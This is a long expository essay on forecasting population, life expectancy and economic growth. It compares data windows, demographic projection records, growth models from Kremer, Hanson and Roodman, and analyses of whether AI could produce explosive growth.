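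The date when the fitted population becomes infinite is also hard to determine, even with good data. Yakovenko describes earlier work by Johansen and Sornette, who fitted curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 to population figures up to 2000. All three dates gave decent fits with small changes in the exponent, from 0.88 to 1.14.

Yakovenko extends the curve past the present by replacing the infinity with a peak. In the new formula, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. The formula fits the data from 1700 to 2023 closely, but both predictions look wrong. The world had 8.06 billion people in 2023 and was adding roughly 70 million a year, enough to pass 8.23 billion by about the end of 2025. The predicted fall is even less plausible. Even if 75 million people died every year between 2030 and 2062, which is more than die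 now, deaths would total 2.4 billion, so the population could shrink that much only if there were almost no births for 32 years. Like the 1960 formula, this one does not model births or deaths, so it cannot rule out such a result.

### The United Nations record

Demographers avoid such results by projecting each age group separately. In the cohort-component method, they divide a country's population by sex and five-year age group. They apply death rates to each group, birth rates to women of childbearing age, and an estimate of migration. This gives the population five years later, and they repeat the calculation to project further ahead. The method works well partly because populations turn over slowly. Around half the people alive in 2000 will probably still be alive in 2050.

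The method produces poor forecasts if the assumed rates are wrong. In its 1951 projections, the UN assumed that birth and death rates would stay at their 1946–48 levels. Death rates fell instead, and the projections were too low. The projections also started from an estimate of China's population that was about 100 million too low. According to Our World in Data, projections from the 1950s were often wrong by more than 10%.

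Later projections were much more accurate. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), edited by John Bongaarts and Rodolfo Bulatao, found that UN projections made from 1958 onward missed the world population in 2000 by an average of 2.8%. All of them were too high, mainly because fertility in several countries fell faster than expected in the 1990s. The worst, from 1968, was 7% too high.

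Errors for single countries were much larger, because country errors offset one another in a world total. The National Research Council compared nine sets of projections from the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau with simpler methods that continued each country's recent growth rate or assumed no growth. The table shows the average size of the country errors, ignoring direction. The figures for the published projections leave out errors in the starting population, because the simpler methods began from corrected figures.

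| Method | 5 years ahead | 10 years | 20 years | 25 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Published projections | 2.4% | 5.0% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| Growth of the last 5 years continues | 2.6% | 5.7% | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| Growth of the last 10 years continues | 2.8% | 5.9% | 14.4% | 17.7% |
| No growth | 9.2% | 17.4% | 30.6% | 36.2% |

Demographers' five-year forecasts were hardly more accurate than extrapolating the latest growth rate. Their advantage grew with the horizon, and at 25 years their errors were about a third smaller. Extrapolating from ten years of past growth instead of five made little difference. It was slightly less accurate at first and slightly more accurate by 25 years, but both versions missed the same changes in fertility.

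Sudden changes in population growth caused some of the largest forecast errors. In about two dozen countries, the yearly growth rate rose or fell by at least 2.5 percentage points between one five-year period and the next, often because of war or mass migration. Errors for these countries were two to three times as large as for others. A sharp fall in growth was usually followed by a sharp rise, so a forecaster who treated the first change as permanent would often have made the forecast worse.

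### Fertility and the pull of replacement

Demographers measure fertility by the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1, called the replacement level, keeps a population steady in the long run if death rates are low and nobody migrates. The projections that the National Research Council examined overestimated fertility by an average of 0.1 children per woman after 5 years, 0.2 after 10 and 0.3 after 20. The typical error, regardless of direction, was 0.4 children after 5 years and 0.8 after 20.

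For a long time, the UN's main projections assumed that fertility would settle near replacement, falling to about 2.1 children per woman in high-fertility countries and recovering in countries already below that level. Replacement is the level at which a population stops growing, and couples have no particular reason to aim for it. It was never the average of a reference class, so the assumption only resembled regression to the mean. The UN began to project fertility below replacement for most developing countries only in 2002.

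In South Korea, the extreme case, fertility dropped below replacement in the 1980s and kept falling, while successive UN projections showed it leveling off and recovering. It reached 0.72 births per woman in 2023, about a third of the replacement level, before edging up to 0.75 in 2024. A straight-line projection of the decline would have been more accurate than the UN's for most of that time, although it would eventually have fallen below zero.

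In *The Projection Problem* (2003), Robert Wyman objected to the opposite assumption, that fertility would keep falling. He argued that there was little reason to project this because nobody understood why fertility was falling. World fertility has nevertheless fallen since then, from about 2.7 children per woman to about 2.2. A trend can be a useful guide even when its causes are unclear, but this one doesn't show where fertility will stop falling. The National Research Council's list of unknowns began with how low fertility would fall.

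In 2015 the UN projected a world population of 11.2 billion in 2100, about a billion more than it had projected in 2010. Its 2024 projection for 2100 is about 10.2 billion, after a peak in the 2080s. The demographer Wolfgang Lutz said in Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) that many agencies' projections were flawed. His own study concluded that population would probably never double again and put a possible peak at 10.6 billion within 80 years, which is close to what the UN now expects.

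### Life expectancy and its broken ceilings

Forecasters of life expectancy more often made the opposite mistake, expecting progress to stop too soon. Keilman found that UN projections starting from 1970 put world life expectancy at 60.7 years for 1985–90, but it reached 63.0. Projections from 1985 were still 1.5 years too low for the same period, and an update two years later was 0.9 years too high.

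The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel examined a much longer period in 2002. For each year since 1840, they took women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest. This record rose in an almost straight line for 160 years, by nearly three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Experts repeatedly proposed limits to it. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a maximum of about 65 years, which women in New Zealand had already passed. On average, the record passed such limits within about five years of their publication.

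Those who proposed limits based them on the biology of aging and on how many deaths medicine could still prevent, but they could not foresee which advances would come next. The long trend reflected many separate improvements, from clean water to heart drugs, so it could continue after any one of them ran out. Tracking the record also made the trend smoother than any single country's history, because when the leading country fell behind, another took its place.

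A record for the best country says little about how long people will live in a particular one. For that, many forecasters use a method that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992:

ln *m*(*x*, *t*) = *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*k*(*t*)

Here *m* is the death rate at age *x* in year *t*, *a* is the average pattern of death rates by age, and *k* is an index of overall mortality (unrelated to the exponent *k* in the population equation). The factor *b* is how strongly the death rate at each age responds to changes in the index. The forecaster estimates *a*, *b* and *k* from past data and usually projects the index as a random walk with drift. Starting the data in a different year changes the estimated drift and therefore the whole forecast.

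The starting year also matters because *b* stays fixed. Rich countries made their largest gains against childhood deaths in the first half of the twentieth century, and made much more progress at older ages in the second half. Suppose the death rate at age 70 fell by 0.5% a year for 50 years and then 1.5% a year for another 50. A fit to the whole century projects a fall of 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. A fit to the last 50 years projects a fall of 36% over the same period. Lee and Timothy Miller tested the method on past data in 2001 and found that it tended to underestimate later gains in life expectancy. They suggested starting from 1950. Heather Booth and colleagues proposed choosing the starting year by checking how far back the index follows a straight line.

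Record life expectancy has since begun to rise more slowly. Life expectancy for Japanese women rose from 84.6 years in 2000 to about 87.7 in 2020, but Oeppen and Vaupel's trend line would have put it at about 89.5, almost two years too high. Twenty years is a short test of a 160-year trend. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. Most deaths in those countries now occur at advanced ages, so each further year of life expectancy requires larger cuts in death rates than before.

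### The best window for each quantity

Projecting births and deaths separately forecast world population better than extrapolating from two thousand years of totals or from the 1950s alone. A longer series of totals could not have helped, because fertility had not fallen worldwide in any earlier period. The useful evidence came from a few countries that had gone through the demographic transition early, so choosing a good reference class mattered more than choosing a time window.

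Recent decades were the better guide to fertility, because birth rates had changed direction too recently for earlier centuries to be relevant. No data supported the idea that fertility would return to replacement level. A very long window worked better for record life expectancy, which rose at the same pace for 160 years even as the causes of progress changed. Forecasts of death rates at each age, however, did better with data from about 1950 onward, because the ages that benefited most from improving health had changed.

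## Economic growth over thousands of years

The long acceleration in world population ended in the 1960s, but growth in total economic output has slowed much less. People who forecast from thousands of years of history have therefore mostly turned to gross world product, though they interpret its history very differently. Using similar figures, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the economy might eventually double within days, and David Roodman fitted a curve that reaches infinity around 2047. Ben Garfinkel found little evidence of any pattern before the industrial era.

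### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times. Economic historians estimate it by multiplying population by average income, and they know little about either. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled one such series in 1990 dollars. Its population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they occasionally made numbers up. Other published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but historians have copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

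Roodman relied on the economic historian Angus Maddison for income figures, which put the world average at $467 a year in 1 CE and $453 in 1000. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed bare subsistence, or $400. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. That assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death. Average income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, but the plague seems to have left surviving Europeans richer.

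Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population in this series grows about 110-fold and income per person by only about half. The ancient output figures are therefore mostly population estimates. They imply these growth rates:

| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---:|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% |
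| 1700–1820 | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% |
| 1970–2019 | 3.5% |

Growth clearly sped up after 1700, but the earlier pattern is much less certain. Roodman took error margins from a database of past land use, which gives population estimates a margin of 25% in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 100% in 10,000 BCE. A single error of that size could account for most of the apparent early acceleration. In the existing estimates, growth doubled from 0.04% a year before 1 CE to 0.08% a year between 1 CE and 1500. If output in 1 CE was 75% higher than estimated, growth was about 0.045% a year in both periods.

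Roodman checked the effect of such errors by raising or lowering all the figures at once, with the largest changes to the oldest ones. This moved the date of infinite output by only three or four years. But the check shifts every ancient figure in the same direction, so it doesn't cover an error at a single date.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a reason why growth would accelerate. Inventing something takes the same resources however many people use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors. Before industry, better technology mostly fed more people and did little to raise their incomes. A larger population therefore produced more ideas, and the resulting technology supported still more people.

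The model starts with output:

*Y* = *Ap*<sup>*α*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. The exponent *α* is less than one because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Kremer assumed that population grows until income per person falls to a fixed level, which makes population proportional to *A*<sup>1/(1−*α*)</sup>. If land's share of output, 1 − *α*, is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

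Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology then grows at a rate *cp*, where *c* measures inventiveness per person. Combining the two assumptions gives:

growth rate of population = *cp*/(1 − *α*)

This is von Foerster's equation with an exponent of one, but Kremer derived it from assumptions about food and invention. Other assumptions give other exponents. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth still accelerates, but less sharply.

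The model does not imply that populous countries should grow faster today, because ideas cross borders. Belgium can use inventions from everywhere. Kremer therefore looked for places where ideas could not spread. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If they began with similar technology and population density, the largest should have advanced fastest. Kremer compared them as they were in about 1500, when European voyages reconnected them:

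| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming and cities, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had even fewer tools, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if population made no difference, the chance of five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

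That calculation assumes that large regions had no other advantages, but they also had more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. Tasmania may also have been more densely populated than Australia, although Kremer pointed out that much of Australia is desert. The comparison is reasonable evidence that size helped, but it cannot determine the exponent, which heavily affects forecasts of future growth.

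### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson described the same history as a series of separate modes, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, added several exponential curves together. In such a sum, a new mode starts out too small to notice but grows faster than the old one, and eventually makes up most of the economy. A version revised in May 2000 gives these estimates:

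| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson had no good explanation for the 58-year mode, which is there mainly to slow the industrial transition. If one mode grows at 0.2% a year and another at 4.9%, the faster one goes from 10% of the total to 90% in just under a century. The equivalent rise in world growth took about 250 years.

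Hanson preferred a second version, which combines an old mode *x* with a new one *y*:

(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

When *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. Higher values make the switch sharper, and values near zero make it very gradual. The best-fitting values were 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. This version omits the 58-year mode, but its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or grows by about 12% a year. That mode becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. World growth should therefore have been climbing toward 12% for decades, but it has been lower since 1970 than it was in the 1950s and 1960s.

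The sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. This is a weak test, because the sum has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has two or three. The oldest data are also doubtful. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BCE, but Roodman later noticed that the land area and population density behind this estimate imply 9.65 million.

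To forecast the next mode, Hanson treated earlier transitions as a reference class. In the first version, if the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as one of the three modes before it, it ends in 1963, 2032 or 2066. The next mode would then double the economy in 0.05 to 4 years, depending on which past transition it resembled. In Hanson's preferred version, the new doubling time is one to two weeks, and the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996.

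These forecasts changed a lot as the model changed. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* forecast that within about 50 years the economy would be doubling in somewhere between one month and four years. By May 2000 the forecast doubling time was weeks, and in Hanson's final version later that year it was days. Two years of new data could hardly have caused this. The forecasts rest on only three or four transitions, including one from the evolution of larger animal brains to the spread of early humans. With so few cases, small changes in the model produce very different forecasts.

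### Roodman's random hyperbola

Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve but added chance events. The model is roughly:

growth rate = *sy*<sup>*B*</sup> + *δ* + random shock

As before, *y* is the size of the economy. The first term makes growth rise with size, and *δ* allows for steady losses, such as tools wearing out or people forgetting skills. Shocks arrive continuously and have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Roodman chose the parameter values that made the actual history since 10,000 BCE most probable.

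The estimated exponent *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy twice as large grows about 1.5 times as fast. The model's median date for infinite output, starting from output in 2019, is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The modeled chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, which is absurdly low because the calculation assumes that the equation is right.

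Roodman also fitted the model with earlier data and with yearly figures after 1950:

| Data begin | Figures after 1950 | Exponent *B* | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |

Leaving out 990,000 years of prehistory moves the projected date by only 6 to 13 years, while using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures for the last seven decades moves it by 19 to 26 years. Roodman preferred the ten-yearly figures because yearly ones include short-lived booms and slumps, which could make growth's long-term tendency to accelerate look weaker than it is.

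Simulated histories from Roodman's preferred fit look realistic, with actual output mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 runs. But the model was fitted to that same history. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, even when the model was fitted to all the earlier data. Since 1960 it has been surprisingly low. If the model were right, high and low surprises would be mixed at random, so these long streaks suggest that it is missing something important.

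For 2019 levels of output, Roodman's equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was about 3%. When the model was fitted to data ending in 2000, its median date for output becoming infinite was 2031. Adding 19 more years of data delayed that date by 16 years, to 2047.

### One acceleration or several episodes

Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* argues that the early figures are too unreliable to show that growth was hyperbolic. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Without reliable early data, the clearest evidence of acceleration is the rise in growth around the industrial revolution, which a one-off transition explains at least as well as a 10,000-year trend.

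Garfinkel also fitted a growth equation to population estimates ending in 1700. The estimated exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which corresponds to ordinary exponential growth, and values high enough to produce a strong acceleration, so data from before the industrial revolution are compatible with both.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to size, as in Kremer's model. That model requires an exponent of one, but growth accelerates with any exponent above zero, so rejecting Kremer's model would not rule out Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The correction is fair, but it does not make the ancient data any better, and Roodman agreed that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

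Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, also replied to the essay. He accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but thought that dropping them did little to favor a model of separate growth episodes, which needs more parameters than a hyperbola. He also argued that the better data after 1500 show the growth rate rising over several centuries, whereas a switch between two steady rates should have been faster. Garfinkel answered that industry spread unevenly from country to country, so even a single transition would look gradual in world totals.

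Only one acceleration in world economic growth is well documented, the one between about 1500 and 1950. Extending the data window from 500 years to 12,000 therefore adds little reliable information about acceleration, and one case cannot show whether accelerations recur. Even if past accelerations were separate episodes, another could follow, as Hanson's forecasts show.

### Forecasts for 2100 from three windows

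The next table applies three methods to Roodman's series. It gives world output in 2100 as a multiple of output in 2019.

| Method | Data since 10,000 BCE | Data since 1700 | Data since 1950 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average growth continues | 1.08 | 3.8 | 22 |
| Growth depends on size | Infinite by 2047 | Infinite by about 2070 | 8 |
| Latest growth mode continues | 42 | 22 | 22 |

The first row projects each window's average growth forward, at 0.09% a year for the longest window, 1.7% for the window since 1700 and 3.9% for the window since 1950. The second row uses Roodman's fit for the longest window. For the other two, it uses a straight line fitted to the logarithms of growth and size, which gives exponents of 0.38 since 1700 and −0.16 since 1950. Growth since 1950 has tended to fall as the economy became larger, so the forecast from that window slows to just over 2% a year by 2100. The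 third row uses Hanson's 15-year doubling time for the longest window and average growth since 1950 for the other two.

Using a longer stretch of history lowers the growth forecast if we project the average growth rate, but raises it if we let the growth rate depend on the size of the economy. If growth comes in modes, meaning periods that each have a roughly constant growth rate, the older data hardly affect the forecast unless another mode begins. But if a mode with a one-year doubling time began in 2066, output would double 34 times by 2100.

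A simple backtest favors the postwar window. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Projecting average growth from 1950 to 2000 forward would have predicted a 2.1-fold increase. With the same cutoff, average growth since 1700 would have predicted a 1.3-fold increase, and average growth since 10,000 BCE almost no change. Roodman's curve, which reaches infinity in 2031, implied roughly a fivefold increase. But this test covers only 19 years, and a period that short could easily pass without a transition of the kind Hanson described.

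### Why growth stopped accelerating

World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s, 3.1% in the 1980s and 1990s, and 3.6% between 2010 and 2019. These rates include growth from poorer countries catching up by adopting existing technology. In the United States, which has long been among the richest countries, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration.

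The demographic transition offers an explanation. In Kremer's model, extra output supports more people, who produce more ideas. Once richer families began having fewer children, extra output no longer led to more inventors. Kremer describes an equation from the economist Charles Jones that shows what happens next:

growth rate of technology = *n*/(1 − *φ*)

Here *n* is the growth rate of population, and *φ* measures how much existing technology helps people invent more. *φ* is below one if each percentage improvement becomes harder as technology advances. If *φ* is 0.5 and population grows by 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. Steady population growth therefore improves technology at a constant rate, and if population stops growing, progress slows toward zero.

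Davidson points out that models of this kind are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880. They also produce accelerating growth whenever extra output leads to extra people, so they can explain both the long acceleration and its end, which neither Hanson's modes nor Roodman's curve does. Someone who accepts this account has a good reason not to extrapolate the old acceleration, because extra output no longer leads to extra people.

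The American record is a problem for this account. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but growth in output per person hardly changed. A rising share of workers in research may have offset the slowdown in population growth, but that share can't rise forever. Roodman also doubts that economists have a convincing theory of why growth has been so steady, and thinks this steady period could be a pause lasting a century or so.

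### Whether AI could restart the feedback

AI could take the place of the missing inventors. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) considers whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, roughly ten times the current rate. If AI and robots can do all the work that people do, a richer world can build more workers directly, so the feedback between output and invention no longer depends on births.

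In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labor, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labor, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches four. With four times as much output to invest, each input rises by four units over the next generation, from two to six, and output reaches 6 × 6, or 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If labor cannot grow with the economy, the same investment adds much less.

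Growth may stop accelerating if research becomes too difficult. Using American data from 1930 to 2015, Roodman estimates that each 1% improvement in technology made a dollar of research add about 3% less to technology. But when output can increase every input except natural resources, his illustrative model remains unstable until that figure reaches about 9%, so harder research alone would not stop the acceleration in the model. The model does assume that AI can replace people completely.

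A few tasks that AI cannot do might limit economic growth. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, but production still needs every task in fixed proportions. Moving all workers to the remaining 10% would raise output tenfold, and further growth would then depend on those tasks. Spread over 20 years, a tenfold rise is about 12% a year, which is very fast but well short of 30%. If AI learned to do the remaining tasks, growth could continue.

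Natural resources might also run short. When Roodman let production use up resources faster than nature replaced them, simulated output surged and then collapsed. The simulated economy could not respond to scarcity by changing how it used resources, as real economies do, so the result does not predict a collapse, but it does show that an accelerating economy need not keep accelerating.

Davidson also considered the objection that the world economy has never grown by 30% a year. That is a good reason to start with a low probability, but someone in 1700 could have said the same about 3% growth. He argued that economists understand long-run growth too poorly to be confident that it will stay steady, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

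Epoch AI's review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reached a similar conclusion after examining nine objections to explosive growth. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was not justified. They were especially unsure about regulation, physical bottlenecks, and how quickly AI would automate work. The long historical record has little bearing on any of these. It supports the idea that growth accelerates when output can produce more workers and inventors, but it doesn't show when AI will make that possible again.

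## Growth forecasts from modern decades

Most economists forecast growth from national accounts, the official statistics of output and income that many countries have kept since about 1950. These figures are far more reliable than estimates of output in ancient empires, and they cover more than a hundred countries. A forecaster can therefore check whether countries that grow quickly in one decade usually grow quickly in the next.

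A country's growth rate in one decade mostly does not persist into the next. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth in income per person across decades in up to 142 countries. The correlation between one decade and the next ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, and the correlation between the 1970s and the 2000s was −0.02. On average, a country that grew one percentage point faster than others in one decade grew only about 0.3 points faster in the next.

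Pritchett and Summers also tried measuring past growth over 10, 15 and 20 years, and it remained a poor guide to growth in the following decade. The longer windows did somewhat better in the 1980s and somewhat worse more recently, so no length was clearly best.

### The forecast for China

Between 2000 and 2010, China's income per person grew by 9.7% a year, compared with a typical 2% for all countries. Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula, with a weight of 0.3 on China's own record, gives 2 + 0.3 × (9.7 − 2), or about 4.3% a year. Pritchett and Summers used a regression that also allowed for poorer countries growing faster. It predicted 5.0% a year for 2013–23 and 3.3% for the decade after that.

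Other forecasters expected a milder slowdown. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 6.5% a year for 2014–18, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast 6.6% a year from 2011 to 2030.

According to China's official statistics, income per person grew by about 5.6% a year between 2013 and 2023. The regression was about 0.6 points too low, while extrapolating the growth of the 2000s would have given a forecast about four points too high. Some outside economists think the official figures overstate growth, in which case the regression was even closer. But the IMF's five-year forecast was almost exactly right, so recent growth was a good guide for the first few years. The regression's forecast for the second decade looks low so far, since official growth was still about 5% in 2024. India's income per person grew by a little under 5% a year from 2013 to 2023, which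 was also closer to the regression's 4.2% than to the 6.0% of the 2000s.

Pritchett and Summers also warned that China's boom might end abruptly. They listed 28 episodes since 1950 in which a country's income per person grew by more than 6% a year for at least eight years. Growth slowed after 19 of the 21 episodes that had ended, and median growth in the following episode was 2.1%. China's growth has instead slowed gradually, except during the pandemic.

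A narrower reference class would have suggested a smaller slowdown for China. Naked Capitalism's *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (2023) compares China with Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and argues that their slowdowns made China's likely. In Pritchett and Summers's list, growth after those three booms was 3.4%, 3.5% and 4.4%. These figures are closer to China's recent growth than the 2.1% for all countries, but it is easy to pick the right three neighbors in hindsight. In 1980, someone might have compared a populous, fast-growing country with Brazil, where income per person barely grew over the next 22 years.

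Extrapolation works well for countries already growing at about the average rate. Denmark's income per person grew by 1.9% a year in the decades around 1900. Continuing that rate for 94 years gives a figure for 2010 within about 1% of the true one. Pritchett and Summers point out that assuming regression to the mean would have given nearly the same answer, because Denmark's growth was already near the mean.

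This method can predict how far a country's growth will fall back toward the world average, but it takes that average as given. Someone forecasting transformative technology wants to know whether the average itself will rise again, as it did with industrialization.

### How wide to make the range

Climate economists have worked hardest on that question, because they need very long growth forecasts to estimate the damage from today's carbon emissions. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It divides each country's income into a worldwide trend that follows the rich countries and the country's own gap from that trend. The gaps typically take more than two centuries to halve.

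The worldwide trend has a drift, *m*, which can wander from year to year:

*m*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1 − *ρ*)*μ* + *ρm*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + random shock

Here *μ* is the long-run average growth rate, and *ρ* determines how long departures from it last. If *ρ* is 0.993, half of any departure remains after 100 years. Growth can therefore stay high or low for generations, but in the model, it always drifts back toward the same average.

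The model's median forecast is that world income per person will grow 2.0% a year over the next 100 years, with a 67% range of 1.1% to 3.0%. After a century, average income would be three times today's level at the low end of that range and 19 times at the high end.

The width of this range depends heavily on how much the drift changes over time, which is hard to estimate from a century of data. Müller and colleagues had to start with a judgment about this, and the data barely changed it. When they assumed the drift changes half as much, the range narrowed to between 1.5% and 2.9%, and when they assumed it changes 50% more, the range widened to between 0.7% and 3.1%. Dropping the data before 1950 made almost no difference, since both periods fall within the industrial era and so have similar average growth.

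Using data from many countries kept the forecasts from becoming absurd. When the model used only South Korea's history, its median forecast was that Koreans would be more than six times as rich as Americans within a century. But even with many countries, the predicted ranges could still be too high. In a backtest with data up to 1977, 57% of countries ended up in the bottom quarter of their predicted range 20 years later, when only 25% should have. Forecasts starting in 1987 and 1997 did much better.

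*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of experts with a statistical model based on Müller and Watson's method. The experts gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for growth in income per person in the world and its major regions (Christensen, 2015, describes the survey while it was under way). The study's main estimate was median world growth of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly normal, there is an 80% chance that growth will be between 0.7% and 3.5% a year.

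Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, looked even further ahead, to 2300. They asked ten economists, including Pritchett and Charles Jones, for growth forecasts. Nine of the ten also gave ranges for 11 quantities whose true values the researchers knew. In the combined forecast, the researchers gave weight to the six whose ranges matched the true values well enough.

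| Forecast of growth in income per person | Period | Range per year | Chance of falling inside |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Müller and colleagues | Next 100 years | 1.1% to 3.0% | 67% |
| Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus | 2010–2100 | 0.7% to 3.5% | 80% |
| Experts surveyed by Rennert and colleagues | 2020–2300 | −0.6% to 4.4% | 98% |

The three forecasts broadly agree, but they are not independent. All of them rely on economists' judgment, on modern growth data, or on both.

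### Room for another industrial revolution

Whether these ranges allow for a change as large as the industrial revolution depends on whether we measure that change in percentage points or as a ratio. Growth in world output rose from about 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1700 to 2.1% between 1870 and 1913, which is an increase of about two percentage points and a ratio of about ten.

Adding two percentage points to today's growth would bring it to about 4% per person a year. In Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus's distribution, average growth has a roughly 4% chance of being at least that high. A tenfold increase would mean growth of about 20% a year, far outside every range in the table. Even if growth reached 20% only in 2070, after 50 more years at 2%, it would average nearly 11% over the century.

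The assumptions in Müller and colleagues' model almost rule out such a jump. The largest value they allowed for the drift's long-run standard deviation was two percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 20% would be a nine-standard-deviation event. The model also implies that growth should return to its old average afterwards, which it never did after industrialization.

Müller and colleagues' model left little room for extreme growth, and Rennert and colleagues left even less. They used the model for their own projections but cut off the most extreme paths, because no country had ever grown or shrunk so fast for so long. The fastest growth on record over a 50-year period was Equatorial Guinea's, at 7.0% a year. The cuts affected less than 1% of the projections at each end and prevented results such as an average world income of more than $10 billion per person in 2300. This was probably sensible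 for estimating climate damage, but the same rule applied in 1700 would have ruled out modern growth.

These ranges are therefore reasonable if growth keeps working as it has since industrialization. Someone who thinks that AI might change how growth works has to estimate the probability of that separately, and the width of the ranges does not help with that estimate.

### Nordhaus's search for early signs

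A forecaster can also look for early signs that growth is about to change. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for evidence that advances in computing and AI will eventually make growth accelerate sharply. Whether they will depends on how well computers can replace other inputs, especially workers. If computers are good substitutes, cheaper computing can keep raising output even when the number of workers stays the same; otherwise, the shortage of workers will increasingly hold the economy back.

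*Failed Singularity Model*, a post by Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the main simulation. The number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above one, the economy spends a larger share of its income on computers as they become cheaper. Growth then speeds up, although the rate of innovation never changes.

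If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25, each 1% rise in effective capital per worker raises the ratio of capital income to labor income by 0.2%. At 10% growth a year, the ratio rises by about 2% a year. If capital starts with a third of all income, its share would take about 145 years to reach 90% at that pace, or less if people invested part of their growing income in more machines. An approaching singularity of this kind should therefore be visible decades in advance.

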